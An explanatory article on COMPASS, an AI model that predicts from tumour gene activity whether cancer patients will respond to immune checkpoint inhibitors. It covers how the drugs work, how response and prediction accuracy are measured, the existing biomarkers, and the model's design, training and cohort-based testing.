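# COMPASS: an AI model that predicts which cancer patients respond to immunotherapy

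## Checkpoint inhibitors and the difficulty of predicting who responds

Immune checkpoint inhibitors are cancer drugs that free T cells, the immune cells that kill infected and abnormal cells, to attack a tumour. Most block one of three proteins, PD-1, PD-L1 or CTLA-4, that normally hold T cells back. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first, ipilimumab, for advanced melanoma in 2011. In *How many people in the US are eligible for and respond to checkpoint inhibitors*, Haslam, Olivier and Prasad (2025) count eleven drugs approved for 20 types of advanced cancer by 2023.

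Some patients whose cancer had spread live for years on checkpoint inhibitors. Most get no such benefit, and doctors cannot reliably tell the two groups apart before treatment. COMPASS, an AI model that Harvard Medical School researchers and their colleagues published in July 2026, uses gene activity in a tumour sample to predict whether a patient will respond. Simpler tests for predicting response already exist, some of them in routine use, and the value of COMPASS depends on how much it improves on them.

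### How the drugs work

T cells recognise a tumour by antigens, abnormal protein fragments on the surface of its cells. Before a T cell can attack, it must bind such an antigen with its receptor on a specialised antigen-presenting cell and receive a second signal through CD28, a protein on its own surface. Checkpoint proteins weaken these signals. *Checkpoint therapy in cancer treatment* (Bicak, Cimen Bozkus and Bhardwaj, 2024) explains that they normally prevent an immune response so strong that it damages healthy tissue, but they can also protect a tumour.

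CTLA-4 acts early, mainly in the lymph nodes, where T cells first meet their antigen. CD28 receives its signal from CD80 and CD86, two molecules on the antigen-presenting cell. Shortly after activation, T cells produce more CTLA-4, which competes with CD28 for those molecules, according to *Reshaping the Battlefield*, a review of checkpoint treatment in melanoma. Ipilimumab binds CTLA-4, leaving CD80 and CD86 free to bind CD28. More T cells then multiply, and together they recognize a wider range of targets.

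PD-1 acts later, mostly in the body's tissues and in the tumour. It sits on activated T cells, and many tumour cells carry its partner, PD-L1. When the two bind, the T cell's signals weaken, and over time it loses much of its ability to divide and kill, a state called exhaustion. Antibodies against PD-1 (pembrolizumab, nivolumab) or PD-L1 (atezolizumab) prevent the binding and can restore that ability. Because CTLA-4 and PD-1 act at different points, doctors can block both at once, which produces more responses and more side effects.

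All of these drugs remove a brake on an immune attack, but they rely on the immune system to mount it. They therefore do little against a tumour that has no recognisable antigens or that T cells cannot enter. Most prediction methods, including COMPASS, look for signs that an attack is possible or already under way.

### How many patients respond, and the cost to the rest

Between 10 and 40 percent of patients in clinical trials respond to checkpoint inhibitors, depending on the type of cancer, according to a Harvard Medical School release. In *Comparison of RECIST 1.1 and iRECIST*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2021) pooled eleven studies with 6,210 patients and found that about 24 percent of them responded, with rates in single studies ranging from 13 to 35 percent. Early figures in *Tumor matrix remodeling and novel immunotherapies* show that 30 to 40 percent of melanoma patients responded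 to a single drug and more than half to a combination, compared with about 20 percent of patients with the most common form of lung cancer and 13 percent of those with head and neck cancers.

Haslam and colleagues estimate a lower figure, that 20 percent of all US patients with advanced cancer would respond. Only 57 percent of those patients have a cancer for which a checkpoint inhibitor is approved, so the estimated response rate among eligible patients is a little over a third.

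For everyone else, the treatment carries risk without benefit. T cells without their usual restraint can attack healthy organs. According to Bicak and colleagues, common side effects include rashes, bowel inflammation and thyroid disease, while rarer and more dangerous ones include inflammation of the heart muscle, lungs, liver or brain. *Advances in improving cancer immunotherapy with nanotechnology* reports that up to 20 percent of patients on ipilimumab have severe side effects. Responders have them too, perhaps more often. In studies of lung cancer, patients with such side effects survived 20.5 months, compared with 8.5 months for those without, but part of that gap may arise because people who live longer have more time to develop a side effect.

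Non-responders also lose time. Patients in trials usually have a scan every six to eight weeks, as *Incorporating lesion-to-lesion heterogeneity into early oncology decision making* notes, so a cancer can grow for that long before anyone sees that the drug has failed. Meanwhile, the patient goes without the treatment they might have tried next.

The opposite mistake, wrongly predicting that a patient won't respond, can do more harm because it could deny the patient one of the long remissions that made these drugs famous. Former US president Jimmy Carter lived nine years after being diagnosed with melanoma that had spread to his liver and brain, which ecancer largely credits to pembrolizumab. A useful predictor therefore has to spare non-responders ineffective treatment without excluding many patients who would respond.

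### What counts as a response

Trials define response by the size of tumours on scans. The standard rules are the Response Evaluation Criteria in Solid Tumours, version 1.1 (RECIST 1.1), which Zamboni, Cappello and colleagues (2024) set out in *ESR Essentials*. Before treatment, radiologists select up to five measurable tumours, no more than two in any organ, and add up their longest diameters (for lymph nodes, the shorter diameter). They repeat the measurement on later scans.

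A complete response means that all the tumours have disappeared. A partial response means that the sum has fallen by at least 30 percent from its value before treatment. Progressive disease means that the sum has risen by at least 20 percent and at least 5 millimetres above its lowest value so far, that a new tumour has appeared, or that tumours outside the selected five have unmistakably grown. Anything in between is stable disease.

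Zamboni and colleagues illustrate the thresholds with a woman on chemotherapy for bowel cancer. After three months her tumours had shrunk by 28 percent, which counts as stable disease. After six months the reduction was 45.6 percent, a partial response. At nine months her tumours measured 63.4 percent above their lowest point, which counts as progressive disease. Her first result was two percentage points short of a response, and radiologists measuring the same scan can differ by enough to change a patient's category.

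Predictors such as COMPASS reduce the four categories to two. Patients with a complete or partial response are responders, and those with stable or growing disease are non-responders. According to *Imaging Assessment of Tumor Response in the Era of Immunotherapy*, the convention comes from older treatments, under which stable disease was usually a brief pause before further growth. It fits checkpoint inhibitors less well, because some patients on them stay stable for a long time. In the data that Park and colleagues pooled, 45 to 49 percent of patients had stable disease or better, about twice the share whose tumours shrank enough to count as a response. Between a fifth and a quarter of all patients are therefore classed as non-responders although their cancer was not growing by the RECIST definition.

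T cells flooding into a tumour can make it swell before it shrinks, so a working treatment can look like a failure at first. This effect, called pseudoprogression, has turned out to be a minor problem. Park and colleagues found it in only 3.9 percent of patients. A modified set of rules, iRECIST, accounts for it by requiring a second scan four to eight weeks later to confirm growth, but the response rate was nearly the same under the original and modified rules.

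### Measuring how good a prediction is

Suppose a test scores 100 patients, with higher scores for those more likely to respond. Twenty-five would respond if treated, close to the pooled rate. A doctor decides to treat the patients in the top two score bands.

| Score band | Responders | Non-responders | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 10 | 5 | Response |
| Upper middle | 5 | 15 | Response |
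| Lower middle | 5 | 20 | No response |
| Lowest | 5 | 35 | No response |
| All patients | 25 | 75 | |

*Accuracy* is the share of correct predictions. Out of 100 patients, the test is right about 15 responders and 55 non-responders, so its accuracy is 70 percent. A worthless test that predicts "no response" for everybody would have an accuracy of 75 percent, because 75 of the 100 patients don't respond.

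*Precision* is the share of predicted responders who respond, here 15 of 35, or 43 percent. *Recall* is the share of actual responders the test finds, here 15 of 25, or 60 percent, compared with zero for the worthless test. Medical papers usually call recall "sensitivity" and pair it with *specificity*, the share of non-responders the test correctly rules out, here 55 of 75, or 73 percent.

*F1* combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are:

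F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The imaginary test has an F1 of 0.50. Researchers sometimes also calculate F1 with non-responders as the group to find (0.79 here) and average the two scores. This average, the *macro F1*, is 0.64 for the imaginary test. Liang, Chhuo and colleagues (2026) use macro F1 as their main measure in *Transcriptomic Models for Immunotherapy Response Prediction Show Limited Cross-cohort Generalisability* because accuracy can be high even when a model fails to find the smaller group.

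These measures all depend on the cutoff the doctor chooses, but *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't. It is the chance that a randomly chosen responder has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-responder. The table contains 25 × 75 = 1,875 such pairs. The responder has the higher score in 1,350 of them, counting each tie as half, which gives an AUC of 0.72. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

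The *area under the precision-recall curve* also covers every possible cut-off, but with a focus on the responders. If the doctor treats only the highest band, precision is 67 percent and recall 40 percent. Adding each further band lowers precision to 43, 33 and then 25 percent, and raises recall to 60, 80 and 100 percent. Weighting each precision by the recall gained at that step gives an area of about 0.47. Guessing would score the share of responders, here 0.25, rather than 0.5, so whether 0.47 is a good score depends on how many patients with that cancer respond.

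Precision also depends on the response rate, and this matters in the clinic. If the test's recall stays at 60 percent and its specificity at 73 percent, about 60 percent of its positive predictions are correct in a cancer where 40 percent of patients respond. Where only 10 percent respond, about 20 percent are correct, even though the AUC can be 0.72 in both cancers.

### The markers now in use

Doctors most often use the PD-L1 test. A pathologist stains a tumour sample with an antibody that sticks to PD-L1 and estimates the share of cells that take the stain. The rationale is that if a tumour shields itself with PD-L1, a drug that breaks the bond between PD-1 and PD-L1 should expose it to the immune system.

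Results in lung cancer partly fit that reasoning. *The role of PD-L1 expression as a predictive biomarker* (Davis and Patel, 2019) reports that in one pembrolizumab trial, 45 percent of patients responded when at least half of their tumour cells carried PD-L1, 17 percent when between 1 and 49 percent did, and 11 percent when fewer than 1 percent did. Even in the highest group, more than half of patients did not respond. Across 45 FDA approvals of checkpoint inhibitors up to April 2019, Davis and Patel found that PD-L1 predicted benefit in only 29 percent and failed to do so in 53 percent. The remaining trials had not tested it. These figures probably overstate how well PD-L1 predicts benefit, because they leave out trials that did not lead to an approval.

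Part of the difficulty is in measuring PD-L1. Laboratories use different antibodies to detect it. Some scoring systems count only tumour cells, others immune cells, others both, and the approved cut-offs range from 1 to 50 percent. PD-L1 also varies from one part of a tumour to another and changes over time and with treatment, so a single biopsy may miss it.

A higher cut-off selects fewer non-responders but misses more responders. *Comparative predictive value of immunotherapy biomarkers* (Tuerhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 194 studies with 54,634 patients. A cut-off of 1 percent had a recall of 0.68 and a specificity of 0.48. Among 100 patients with 25 responders, it would select 17 responders and 39 non-responders. A cut-off of 50 percent had a recall of 0.42 and a specificity of 0.78, so it would select 10 or 11 responders and 16 or 17 non-responders. The higher cut-off raises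 precision from 30 to about 39 percent but misses more than half of the people whom the drug would help. Results varied widely between studies, and these averages don't show the large differences between cancers and between assays.

Tumour mutational burden is the number of mutations per million letters of a tumour's DNA, usually counting only those that alter a protein. Altered proteins can yield new antigens, or neoantigens, that T cells recognise as foreign. Only some mutations produce such neoantigens, but a tumour with many mutations is more likely to have one that does.

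The main trial evidence for mutation count as a marker comes from KEYNOTE-158, a study of pembrolizumab in several cancers that *Evaluating Tissue-Agnostic Approvals in Thoracic and Head and Neck Malignancies* summarises. Among patients whose tumours had at least 10 mutations per million letters of DNA, 30 of 102 responded (29 percent), compared with 43 of 688 (6 percent) below that cut-off. The marker's recall was 41 percent, because 43 of the 73 responders fell below the cut-off. The median time before the cancer grew or the patient died was 2.1 months in both groups, and median survival was 11.7 months in the high-mutation group and 12.8 months in the low-mutation group. These figures do not refute the marker, because a median can miss a benefit confined to 29 percent of a group, and the two groups contained different mixtures of cancers. But they do show that a higher response rate need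 not lengthen the typical patient's survival.

Whether mutation count predicts response seems to depend on the cancer. Researchers at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas examined more than 10,000 tumours of 31 types and grouped the cancers by whether tumours with more mutations also had more T cells. MD Anderson's *Study finds high tumor mutation burden predicts immunotherapy response in some* (2021) reports that in cancers where they did, including melanoma, lung and bladder cancer, 39.8 percent of patients with a high mutation count responded, well above the rate among patients with a low count. In cancers where they did not, including breast, prostate and brain cancer, 15.3 percent of patients with a high count responded, a lower rate than among patients with a low count.

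The right threshold is also disputed. *Agnostic Approvals in Oncology* describes a study of 90 patients on atezolizumab in which 38 percent of those with 16 or more mutations per million letters of DNA responded, but only 2 percent of those with between 10 and 16 did. By those figures, the usual cut-off of 10 includes patients who are very unlikely to respond. The count also depends on the test, because one that reads only a panel of cancer genes can give a higher count than one that reads every protein-coding gene.

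Microsatellite instability is a sign that a tumour has many mutations because mismatch repair, the process that normally corrects copying errors in DNA, has failed. The errors then build up, most visibly in microsatellites, which are short DNA sequences repeated many times. A laboratory can look for changes in those repeats or stain the tumour to see whether the repair proteins are missing.

Few markers are as informative as microsatellite instability when they are positive. In *Efficacy, Safety, and Survival Outcomes of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors*, a study of 45 patients with bowel cancer and defective mismatch repair, 60 percent responded. All 16 patients responded in a small rectal cancer trial that Bicak and colleagues cite. Tuerhong and colleagues put the specificity of microsatellite instability at 0.89, the highest of the 13 markers they compared.

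Its recall, at 0.36, was the lowest. Most tumours that respond have intact mismatch repair, and the defect is rare. Even in cancers of the digestive tract, where doctors rely on it most, it occurs in only a small proportion of advanced cases, according to *Next-Generation Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Gastrointestinal Cancers*. Some patients who test positive do not respond, and 24 percent of the 45 patients with bowel cancer had progressive disease as their best result. Different laboratory methods for detecting the defect also sometimes give conflicting results.

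Tuerhong and colleagues calculated an AUC of 0.73 for microsatellite instability, 0.64 for mutational burden and between 0.60 and 0.66 for PD-L1, depending on the cut-off. All three predict response better than chance, but none comes close to separating responders from non-responders.

### Inflamed tumours, immune deserts and gene activity

PD-L1 staining measures one protein, and the two DNA markers measure how foreign a tumour might look to the immune system. None of the three directly measures whether T cells have reached the tumour. Pathologists call a tumour inflamed, or "hot", when immune cells have spread through it, and an immune desert when few or none have. Patients who respond tend to have inflamed tumours, while those who don't tend to have immune deserts. This is expected, because the drugs can only release T cells that are already able to reach their target.

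Several obstacles can keep T cells out of a tumour. *Immuno-Oncology at the Crossroads* (Roznovan, Măruțescu and Gradisteanu Pircalabioru, 2025) describes how VEGF, a growth factor that many tumours secrete, reduces the adhesion molecules on blood vessel walls that T cells need to leave the bloodstream. Other tumours produce too little of the chemical signals that attract T cells. In others, fibroblasts, which make connective tissue, build collagen barriers that hold T cells in the tissue around the cancer cells. These tumours are no easier to treat than immune-desert tumours, even though T cells are close by.

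Whether a tumour is inflamed doesn't reliably predict whether the patient will respond. An inflamed tumour may not respond because it contains regulatory T cells, which suppress other immune cells, or has mutations that make it insensitive to interferon gamma, which attacking T cells release. Some patients with immune deserts, tumours that contain few T cells, do respond. Counting T cells doesn't detect these differences, which is one reason researchers turned to gene activity.

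A cell uses a gene by making RNA copies of it, and the number of copies indicates how active the gene is. In bulk RNA sequencing, a laboratory extracts the RNA from a piece of tumour, reads millions of fragments and works out how many came from each gene. COMPASS takes the results in transcripts per million (TPM), a unit that corrects for the length of each gene and the total amount of RNA read. One sample gives readings for thousands of genes, and these readings combine RNA from cancer cells, T cells, fibroblasts and blood vessels.

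Bulk sequencing cannot separate those cells. Strong activity of a T-cell gene may come from many T cells or from a few very active ones, and the measurement doesn't show whether they were among the cancer cells or outside them. Single-cell sequencing measures each cell separately, so it can distinguish many T cells from a few very active ones, but it doesn't show where they were. However, Liang and colleagues point out that the patient groups with single-cell data are mostly small and tied to one technology, while bulk data cover more patients and more types of cancer. This is a reason to use bulk data for a model that needs many training examples, even though the data are less detailed.

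Researchers had condensed bulk data into scores well before COMPASS. The T-cell-inflamed gene expression profile combines the activity of 18 genes linked to interferon gamma, and a high score indicates that T cells are attacking the tumour. It predicted response to pembrolizumab in several cancers, and Bicak and colleagues consider it a more robust predictor of benefit than PD-L1. But because it mainly measures inflammation, it is little help with inflamed tumours that fail to respond.

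TIDE, short for Tumour Immune Dysfunction and Exclusion, scores a tumour using its gene activity, which it first uses to estimate how many killer T cells the tumour contains. If there are many, the score reflects how closely the tumour resembles others in which killer T cells did not prolong survival. If there are few, it reflects the activity of cell types that keep T cells out, such as fibroblasts and suppressive macrophages. In either case, a high score predicts that treatment will fail.

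Such scores are easy to calculate and inspect, but their designers fix the genes and the formula in advance. Liang and colleagues say this limits how well predefined gene lists can adapt to different tumours. COMPASS instead takes the activity of nearly 16,000 genes as input and learns how to combine them from thousands of tumours.

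## How COMPASS turns gene activity into a prediction

Marinka Zitnik's laboratory at Harvard Medical School developed COMPASS with Roche, the Swiss drug company that sells atezolizumab. Kasianov (2025) reported the collaboration in *Harvard and Roche Develop Foundation AI Model* in May 2025, the same month the researchers posted a preprint that had not yet passed peer review. In the version of its release that ecancer published, the university names no company and credits Harvard researchers "and their colleagues". The peer-reviewed paper, with Wanxiang Shen as first author and Zitnik as senior author, appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 3 July 2026. This account of the model is based on that release, a research summary, the software documentation and outside papers.

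Zitnik Lab's announcement *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Nature Medicine* (2026) describes COMPASS as a "pan-cancer foundation model". A pan-cancer model covers many types of cancer, and a foundation model is one that developers first train on a broad collection of data and then adapt to a particular task. This approach suits the field because many tumours have been sequenced, but few come with a record of how the patient responded to a checkpoint inhibitor. The COMPASS team had 10,184 tumours without such a record and 1,133 patients with one.

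### The input: one tumour as a row of numbers

A prediction starts with bulk RNA sequencing of a tumour sample taken before treatment. *BIOCOMPASS* (Hashim, Soboczenski and Cairns, 2026), a University of York paper that modifies the model, describes one way to turn the RNA fragments into a count for each gene. Programs trim the fragments, align them to a reference human genome and then estimate the counts.

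The software then converts the counts to transcripts per million (TPM). Suppose 400 fragments match a gene 2,000 letters long and 400 match a gene 1,000 letters long. A longer gene yields more fragments for the same number of RNA copies, so the software divides by length, which gives 200 and 400 fragments per thousand letters. If these values add up to 4 million across all genes, scaling the total to 1 million gives the two genes 50 and 100 TPM. TPM is therefore a share of the sample's RNA rather than an absolute amount, so when a few genes become extremely active, the values of all the others fall.

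The *COMPASS* documentation on PyPI, the public index of Python software, describes the input as a table with one row per patient. The first column holds a code for the type of cancer, and each of the other 15,672 columns holds the activity of one gene. These genes include CD274, PDCD1 and CTLA4, which encode PD-L1, PD-1 and CTLA-4. The model therefore receives a measure of PD-L1 at the RNA level, but not the stained-tissue result that doctors use.

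In Zitnik Lab's *COMPASS immune-response remote tool*, the cancer code is a whole number from 0 to 32, matching the 33 cancers in the pretraining data, so other cancers have no code of their own. The tool also requires all 15,672 genes, so a laboratory that measures only a few hundred cannot use it. An older page, Zitnik Lab's *COMPASS Immunotherapy Treatment Prediction Tool*, recommended a minimum of about 100 genes.

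COMPASS does not use scans, mutation counts, blood tests or clinical details such as age and cancer stage. According to ecancer, Zitnik and her colleagues plan to test whether medical records or single-cell data would make it more accurate.

### From genes to concepts

The first part of the model, the encoder, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. It represents each gene as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates that vector using the other genes in the same tumour. In a standard transformer the core of each update is a weighted sum:

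new vector of gene *i* = *w*(*i*,1) × vector of gene 1 + *w*(*i*,2) × vector of gene 2 + …

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The network calculates each weight from the two genes' current vectors, so the weights differ between tumours.

This lets the model interpret a gene's activity in context. Tumour cells may make PD-L1 because attacking T cells release interferon gamma, which switches on the PD-L1 gene, or because of a mutation in the cancer itself. The PD-L1 reading could be the same in both cases, but the activity of interferon-related genes would differ. With enough examples in its training data, a transformer can learn to interpret PD-L1 differently depending on those genes, which a simple average of gene activities cannot do.

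This flexibility requires a lot of computation. With 15,672 genes, a standard transformer calculates about 246 million weights for each round of updates. For researchers who want to repeat the pretraining, version 2.0.4 of the *COMPASS* package on PyPI supplies a subset of 2,475 immune-related genes that runs faster and needs less memory. The subset requires only about 6 million weights per round.

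After the encoder, the model combines the genes into 132 gene signatures. A signature is a set of genes whose joint activity indicates a type of cell or a biological process. One of the simplest, which predates COMPASS, averages the activity of CD8A and CD8B, two genes characteristic of killer T cells. According to Consultant360's *COMPASS AI Model Predicts Immunotherapy Response*, the 132 signatures cover immune cell types, the states of those cells, signalling pathways and tumour biology outside the immune system.

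The model then condenses the signatures into 43 concepts, which include plasma cells (which make antibodies), cytotoxic T cells, cell proliferation and genome integrity. The model scores each concept, and a final classifier turns the scores into a probability of response.

The software lists slightly different totals:

| Stage | Features in the software | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 15,672 | One score per gene |
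| Gene signatures | 133 | 132 signatures and, probably, the cancer type |
| Concepts | 44 | 43 concepts and the cancer type |
| Output | 2 | Non-response and response |

According to Consultant360, the 44th feature at the concept stage is a cancer-type token, a vector representing the type of cancer. This token would also explain why the software has 133 signature features, although the documentation does not say so. The total of 44 concepts given in some papers, including Hashim and colleagues', includes the token. The software can also export each signature and concept as a vector of 32 numbers, for researchers who want more detail than a single score.

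### What the bottleneck does

Engineers call this design a concept bottleneck because everything the model extracts from the 15,672 genes must pass through a few named quantities before it can affect the prediction. A user can then see which quantities raised or lowered the prediction.

An invented example shows how. Suppose the classifier multiplies each concept score by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total *z* into a probability:

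probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A tumour scores 1.5 for cytotoxic T cells, which have a weight of 0.8. It also scores 1.0 for TGF-beta, a signalling protein that can help keep T cells out, and this score has a weight of −1.4. The constant is −0.2, and all other scores are zero. The total is 1.2 − 1.4 − 0.2 = −0.4, which gives a probability of 0.40. Without the TGF-beta signal, the total would be 1.0 and the probability 0.73. The user can conclude that the tumour scored positive for T cells and that its TGF-beta score lowered the prediction.

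The calculation is easy to follow from the concept scores onwards, but less so before them. The encoder mixes information from all the genes before the model forms any concept, so the score for cytotoxic T cells can depend partly on genes that have nothing to do with those cells. Hashim and colleagues object that the concept scores are not checked during training against independent measurements, such as a separate estimate of how many T cells the tumour contains. The concepts are named after the gene signatures that feed them, and only a comparison with other data can show whether each score measures what its name suggests.

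Response rates differ widely between cancers, so a model given the cancer-type token can predict better than chance across a mixed group of patients without learning anything about individual tumours. This information is legitimate, and a doctor would use it too, but it can't distinguish between two patients with the same cancer. In that case, the prediction must depend on the 43 biological concepts.

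### Pretraining on tumours with no recorded response

The pretraining data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public database of molecular measurements from tumours and matched normal tissue. Most of its tumour samples are from the site where the cancer began (primary tumours). Patients on checkpoint inhibitors mostly have advanced disease, and their samples may come from an organ to which the cancer has spread, so the pretraining data only partly resemble theirs.

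Pretraining was self-supervised, meaning that the training task came from the gene data rather than from labels such as "responder". Consultant360 describes the method as contrastive learning, in which a model learns to give similar samples similar vectors and dissimilar samples different ones. Hashim and colleagues specify that it used a triplet loss. A loss is a number that measures how poorly a model does its task, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce it.

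The triplet loss compares three samples at a time: an anchor *a*, a positive *p* that should end up close to the anchor, and a negative *n* that should end up further away. Its general form is:

loss = max(0, *d*(*a*,*p*) − *d*(*a*,*n*) + margin)

Here *d* is the distance between two vectors. The loss is zero when the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, by at least the margin.

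In an example with vectors of only two numbers, the anchor is at (1, 2), the positive at (1, 4) and the negative at (4, 2), and the margin is 2. The positive is 2 units from the anchor and the negative is 3, so the loss is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. The loss is above zero because the negative is only 1 unit further away than the positive, which is less than the margin. If training then moves the positive to (1, 3) and the negative to (5, 2), the distances become 1 and 4, and the sum is 1 − 4 + 2 = −1. The loss cannot be negative, so it is zero, and this triplet causes no further change.

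What a model learns this way depends on how its developers choose the positives and negatives. The documentation and Hashim and colleagues' description are not enough to establish how COMPASS's developers made that choice, or which margin and distance measure they used.

Developers often make the positive by altering the anchor, for example by hiding some of its gene values, and use another tumour as the negative. The model then learns to recognise a tumour despite noisy or missing measurements, while keeping it distinct from other tumours. The positive could also be another tumour of the same type, and the negative a tumour of a different type. That would train the model to tell melanoma from kidney cancer, which helps little in predicting which of two melanoma patients will respond. The term "self-supervised" fits the first method better, since that method needs no labels, but it could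 also describe the second.

The training run may have been small by the standards of modern AI. The documentation's sample code processes 128 tumours at a time and goes through the data 20 times, so with 10,184 tumours it would adjust the weights about 1,600 times. The developers may have used other settings for the released model.

Repeating the pretraining will likely produce a somewhat different model, because the results depend on the hardware, the software version and the random initial weights. The developers offer the code so that others can reproduce their method rather than a particular set of weights.

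COMPASS learned about treatment response only through fine-tuning on 1,133 treated patients, of whom 346 responded. Self-supervised pretraining uses no information about response, so it teaches the model only how tumours resemble and differ from one another. The university's release could mislead readers on this point. In ecancer's text, it says the program used the atlas data to learn "what gene activity correlated with responders and nonresponders" to different checkpoint inhibitors. Pretraining may make the treated patients more informative by giving the model a better description of each tumour, but the evidence linking those descriptions to outcomes comes from about a ninth as many people as the figure of 10,184 suggests.

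### Fine-tuning on patients with known outcomes

In fine-tuning, the model predicts the response of patients whose outcome is known, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to reduce the errors. The 1,133 patients came from 16 cohorts covering seven types of cancer.

The main danger is overfitting. A large network can reduce its errors on a small group by memorising peculiarities of those patients, which then mislead it about new ones. To limit this, developers can freeze parts of the network, which means leaving their weights as pretraining set them. COMPASS has three modes, which differ in how much they freeze:

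| Mode | Encoder | Concept layer | Classifier | Advice in the documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (LFT) | Frozen | Frozen | Trained | For fewer than 30 patients |
| Partial (PFT) | Frozen | Trained | Trained | No cut-off given; used in the sample code |
| Full (FFT) | Trained | Trained | Trained | No cut-off given |

The linear and partial modes gave the best overall results in the developers' tests. Consultant360 calls the linear mode "linear probing", the usual name for fitting a simple classifier to a frozen network's output. The description of the partial mode comes from Hashim and colleagues, who used it in their experiments.

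An earlier release of the *COMPASS* package on PyPI recommended the linear mode for groups of fewer than 50 patients, and a later release gives the figure as 30. Neither number is a safe minimum. A linear classifier with 44 inputs and a constant has 45 adjustable numbers, which is more than the number of patients in a group of 29. If 30 percent of those patients respond, the classifier has only about nine responders to learn from. The linear mode reduces the risk of overfitting in such a group but can't remove it.

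Partial fine-tuning gives the model more freedom to adapt, but its concepts lose some of their meaning. In the linear mode, training changes only how the concept scores influence the prediction, not the scores themselves. In the partial mode, training also changes how the model calculates the scores, in whatever way improves the prediction of response. The score for a given cell type may then become more of a general indicator of response, and two models fine-tuned on different cohorts can give the same tumour different scores for the same concept.

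Hospitals and research groups can fine-tune COMPASS on their own patients' data, starting from either the pretrained model or one the developers have already fine-tuned. They can also export its gene, signature or concept scores without changing the network and use them in their own statistical model, for instance to predict survival instead of response.

The developers provide a version of COMPASS that was only pretrained, one fine-tuned on all 16 cohorts, and others each fine-tuned on all cohorts but one. Anyone who wants to test COMPASS on one of these cohorts needs the version that left it out, because the all-cohort version was trained on those patients' outcomes. The lab's older tool page confuses these versions. For example, it describes the file "pft_leave_Gide" as fine-tuned on the Gide cohort, a group of melanoma patients. The word "leave" and the name of the download folder, which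 abbreviates "leave one cohort out", indicate that this version was fine-tuned on every cohort except Gide.

The lab's current tool uses the all-cohort version. In August 2026, the lab converted that version to a safer file format and ran the original and converted copies on a sample from the Gide cohort. Both produced the same probabilities and the same 44 concept-stage scores. The lab notes that this shows the conversion worked but does not measure clinical accuracy.

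### From probability to a yes or no

COMPASS gives each patient a score for response and another for non-response. The user needs a cut-off to classify the patient. The default in Zitnik Lab's *Immune Compass Tools* is 0.5, and patients at or above it count as likely responders. The lab suggests a cut-off of about 0.3 for users who want to miss fewer responders and, on its older page, about 0.7 for those who want to select fewer non-responders. The invented tumour with a response probability of 0.40 would count as a non-responder under the default and as a responder at 0.3.

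Whether a cut-off of 0.5 balances sensitivity and specificity, as the lab says it does, depends on the patients. About 30 percent of those in the fine-tuning data responded. If the model's probabilities matched real response rates in such a group, they would average about 0.3, and a cut-off of 0.5 would tend to miss many responders and select few non-responders. For a drug that gives some patients years of life, it may be better to miss fewer responders, even if that means selecting more non-responders.

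A score of 0.40 also can't safely be read as a 40 percent chance of response without calibration, a check that about 40 in every 100 patients with that score respond. According to Consultant360, the researchers list calibration across sequencing platforms among the steps still needed. Without it, a laboratory using different equipment or software could get systematically higher or lower probabilities for the same tumours.

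### The missing drug

COMPASS does not take the patient's treatment as an input. *Medea* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent from Zitnik's laboratory that uses COMPASS as one of its tools and gives it only the gene activity and the type of cancer. Hashim and colleagues list the lack of treatment information among the model's weaknesses. The COMPASS software package also includes older gene scores for comparison, and their sample code does specify the drug's target, PD-1.

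In ecancer's report, Zitnik says that AI can identify "who would be most likely to respond to a particular ICI" (immune checkpoint inhibitor). COMPASS can be adapted to one drug by fine-tuning it on patients who received that drug. But any single version gives a tumour the same probability of response whether the patient will receive ipilimumab, pembrolizumab or both. A doctor deciding whether a melanoma patient needs the combination, which has a higher response rate but greater side effects, therefore can't use that version to compare the three options.

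The omission can also distort what the model learns. The 16 cohorts received different drugs, and some received combinations. If patients with one type of cancer received combinations more often, they would respond more often partly for that reason. Without treatment data, the model cannot attribute the difference to the drugs and may attribute it to the type of cancer or to gene activity common in that type. Hashim and colleagues' modified version, BioCOMPASS, addresses this by adding the drug's target and using it to adjust the weight of each concept.

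## The developers' tests on patients already treated

Zitnik's team judged COMPASS by how well it predicted the recorded outcomes of the 1,133 patients in the fine-tuning data. The test is therefore fair only if the model was not trained on the patients whose outcomes it predicts.

### Sixteen cohorts

The patients had seven types of cancer and received six checkpoint inhibitors, according to The Pharma Letter's *AI model improves prediction of immunotherapy response across multiple cancers* (2026). Consultant360 reports that 346 of them (30.5 percent) responded and 787 did not.

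The cohorts vary greatly in size. Hashim and colleagues obtained eight of the 16 from a public data portal:

| Cancer | Drug | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Bladder | Atezolizumab | 298 |
| Kidney | Atezolizumab | 247 |
| Melanoma | Nivolumab | 121 |
| Melanoma | Nivolumab | 73 |
| Melanoma | Nivolumab | 49 |
| Stomach | Pembrolizumab | 45 |
| Melanoma | Ipilimumab | 41 |
| Melanoma | Pembrolizumab | 26 |

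These eight cohorts have 900 patients in the portal. If the COMPASS team used all of them, the other eight cohorts had only 233 patients, or about 29 each.

Some cohorts also mixed treatments. In the Gide melanoma cohort, 41 patients received a PD-1 drug alone and 31 received it with a CTLA-4 drug, according to Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Transcriptomic Biomarkers for Immune Checkpoint Blockades*. They also found that the original studies defined responders differently. Some used tumour shrinkage, some used the time until the cancer grew, and some used both. Kang and colleagues counted patients with stable disease as responders if their cancer went more than six months without growing. COMPASS's developers counted all stable disease as non-response, so accuracy figures from the two projects aren't comparable, even for the same patients.

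### Leaving out one cohort at a time

The main test is a leave-one-cohort-out test. With the bladder cancer cohort as the example, it works like this:

1. The researchers set aside all 298 bladder cancer patients.
2. They take the pretrained model and fine-tune it on the other 15 cohorts, here 835 patients.
3. The fine-tuned model calculates a probability of response for each bladder cancer patient from gene activity and cancer type.
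4. The researchers compare the predictions with the recorded responses and work out the accuracy for that cohort.
5. They go back to the pretrained model and repeat the process with another cohort, until they have left out each of the 16 once.

The researchers then average the results.

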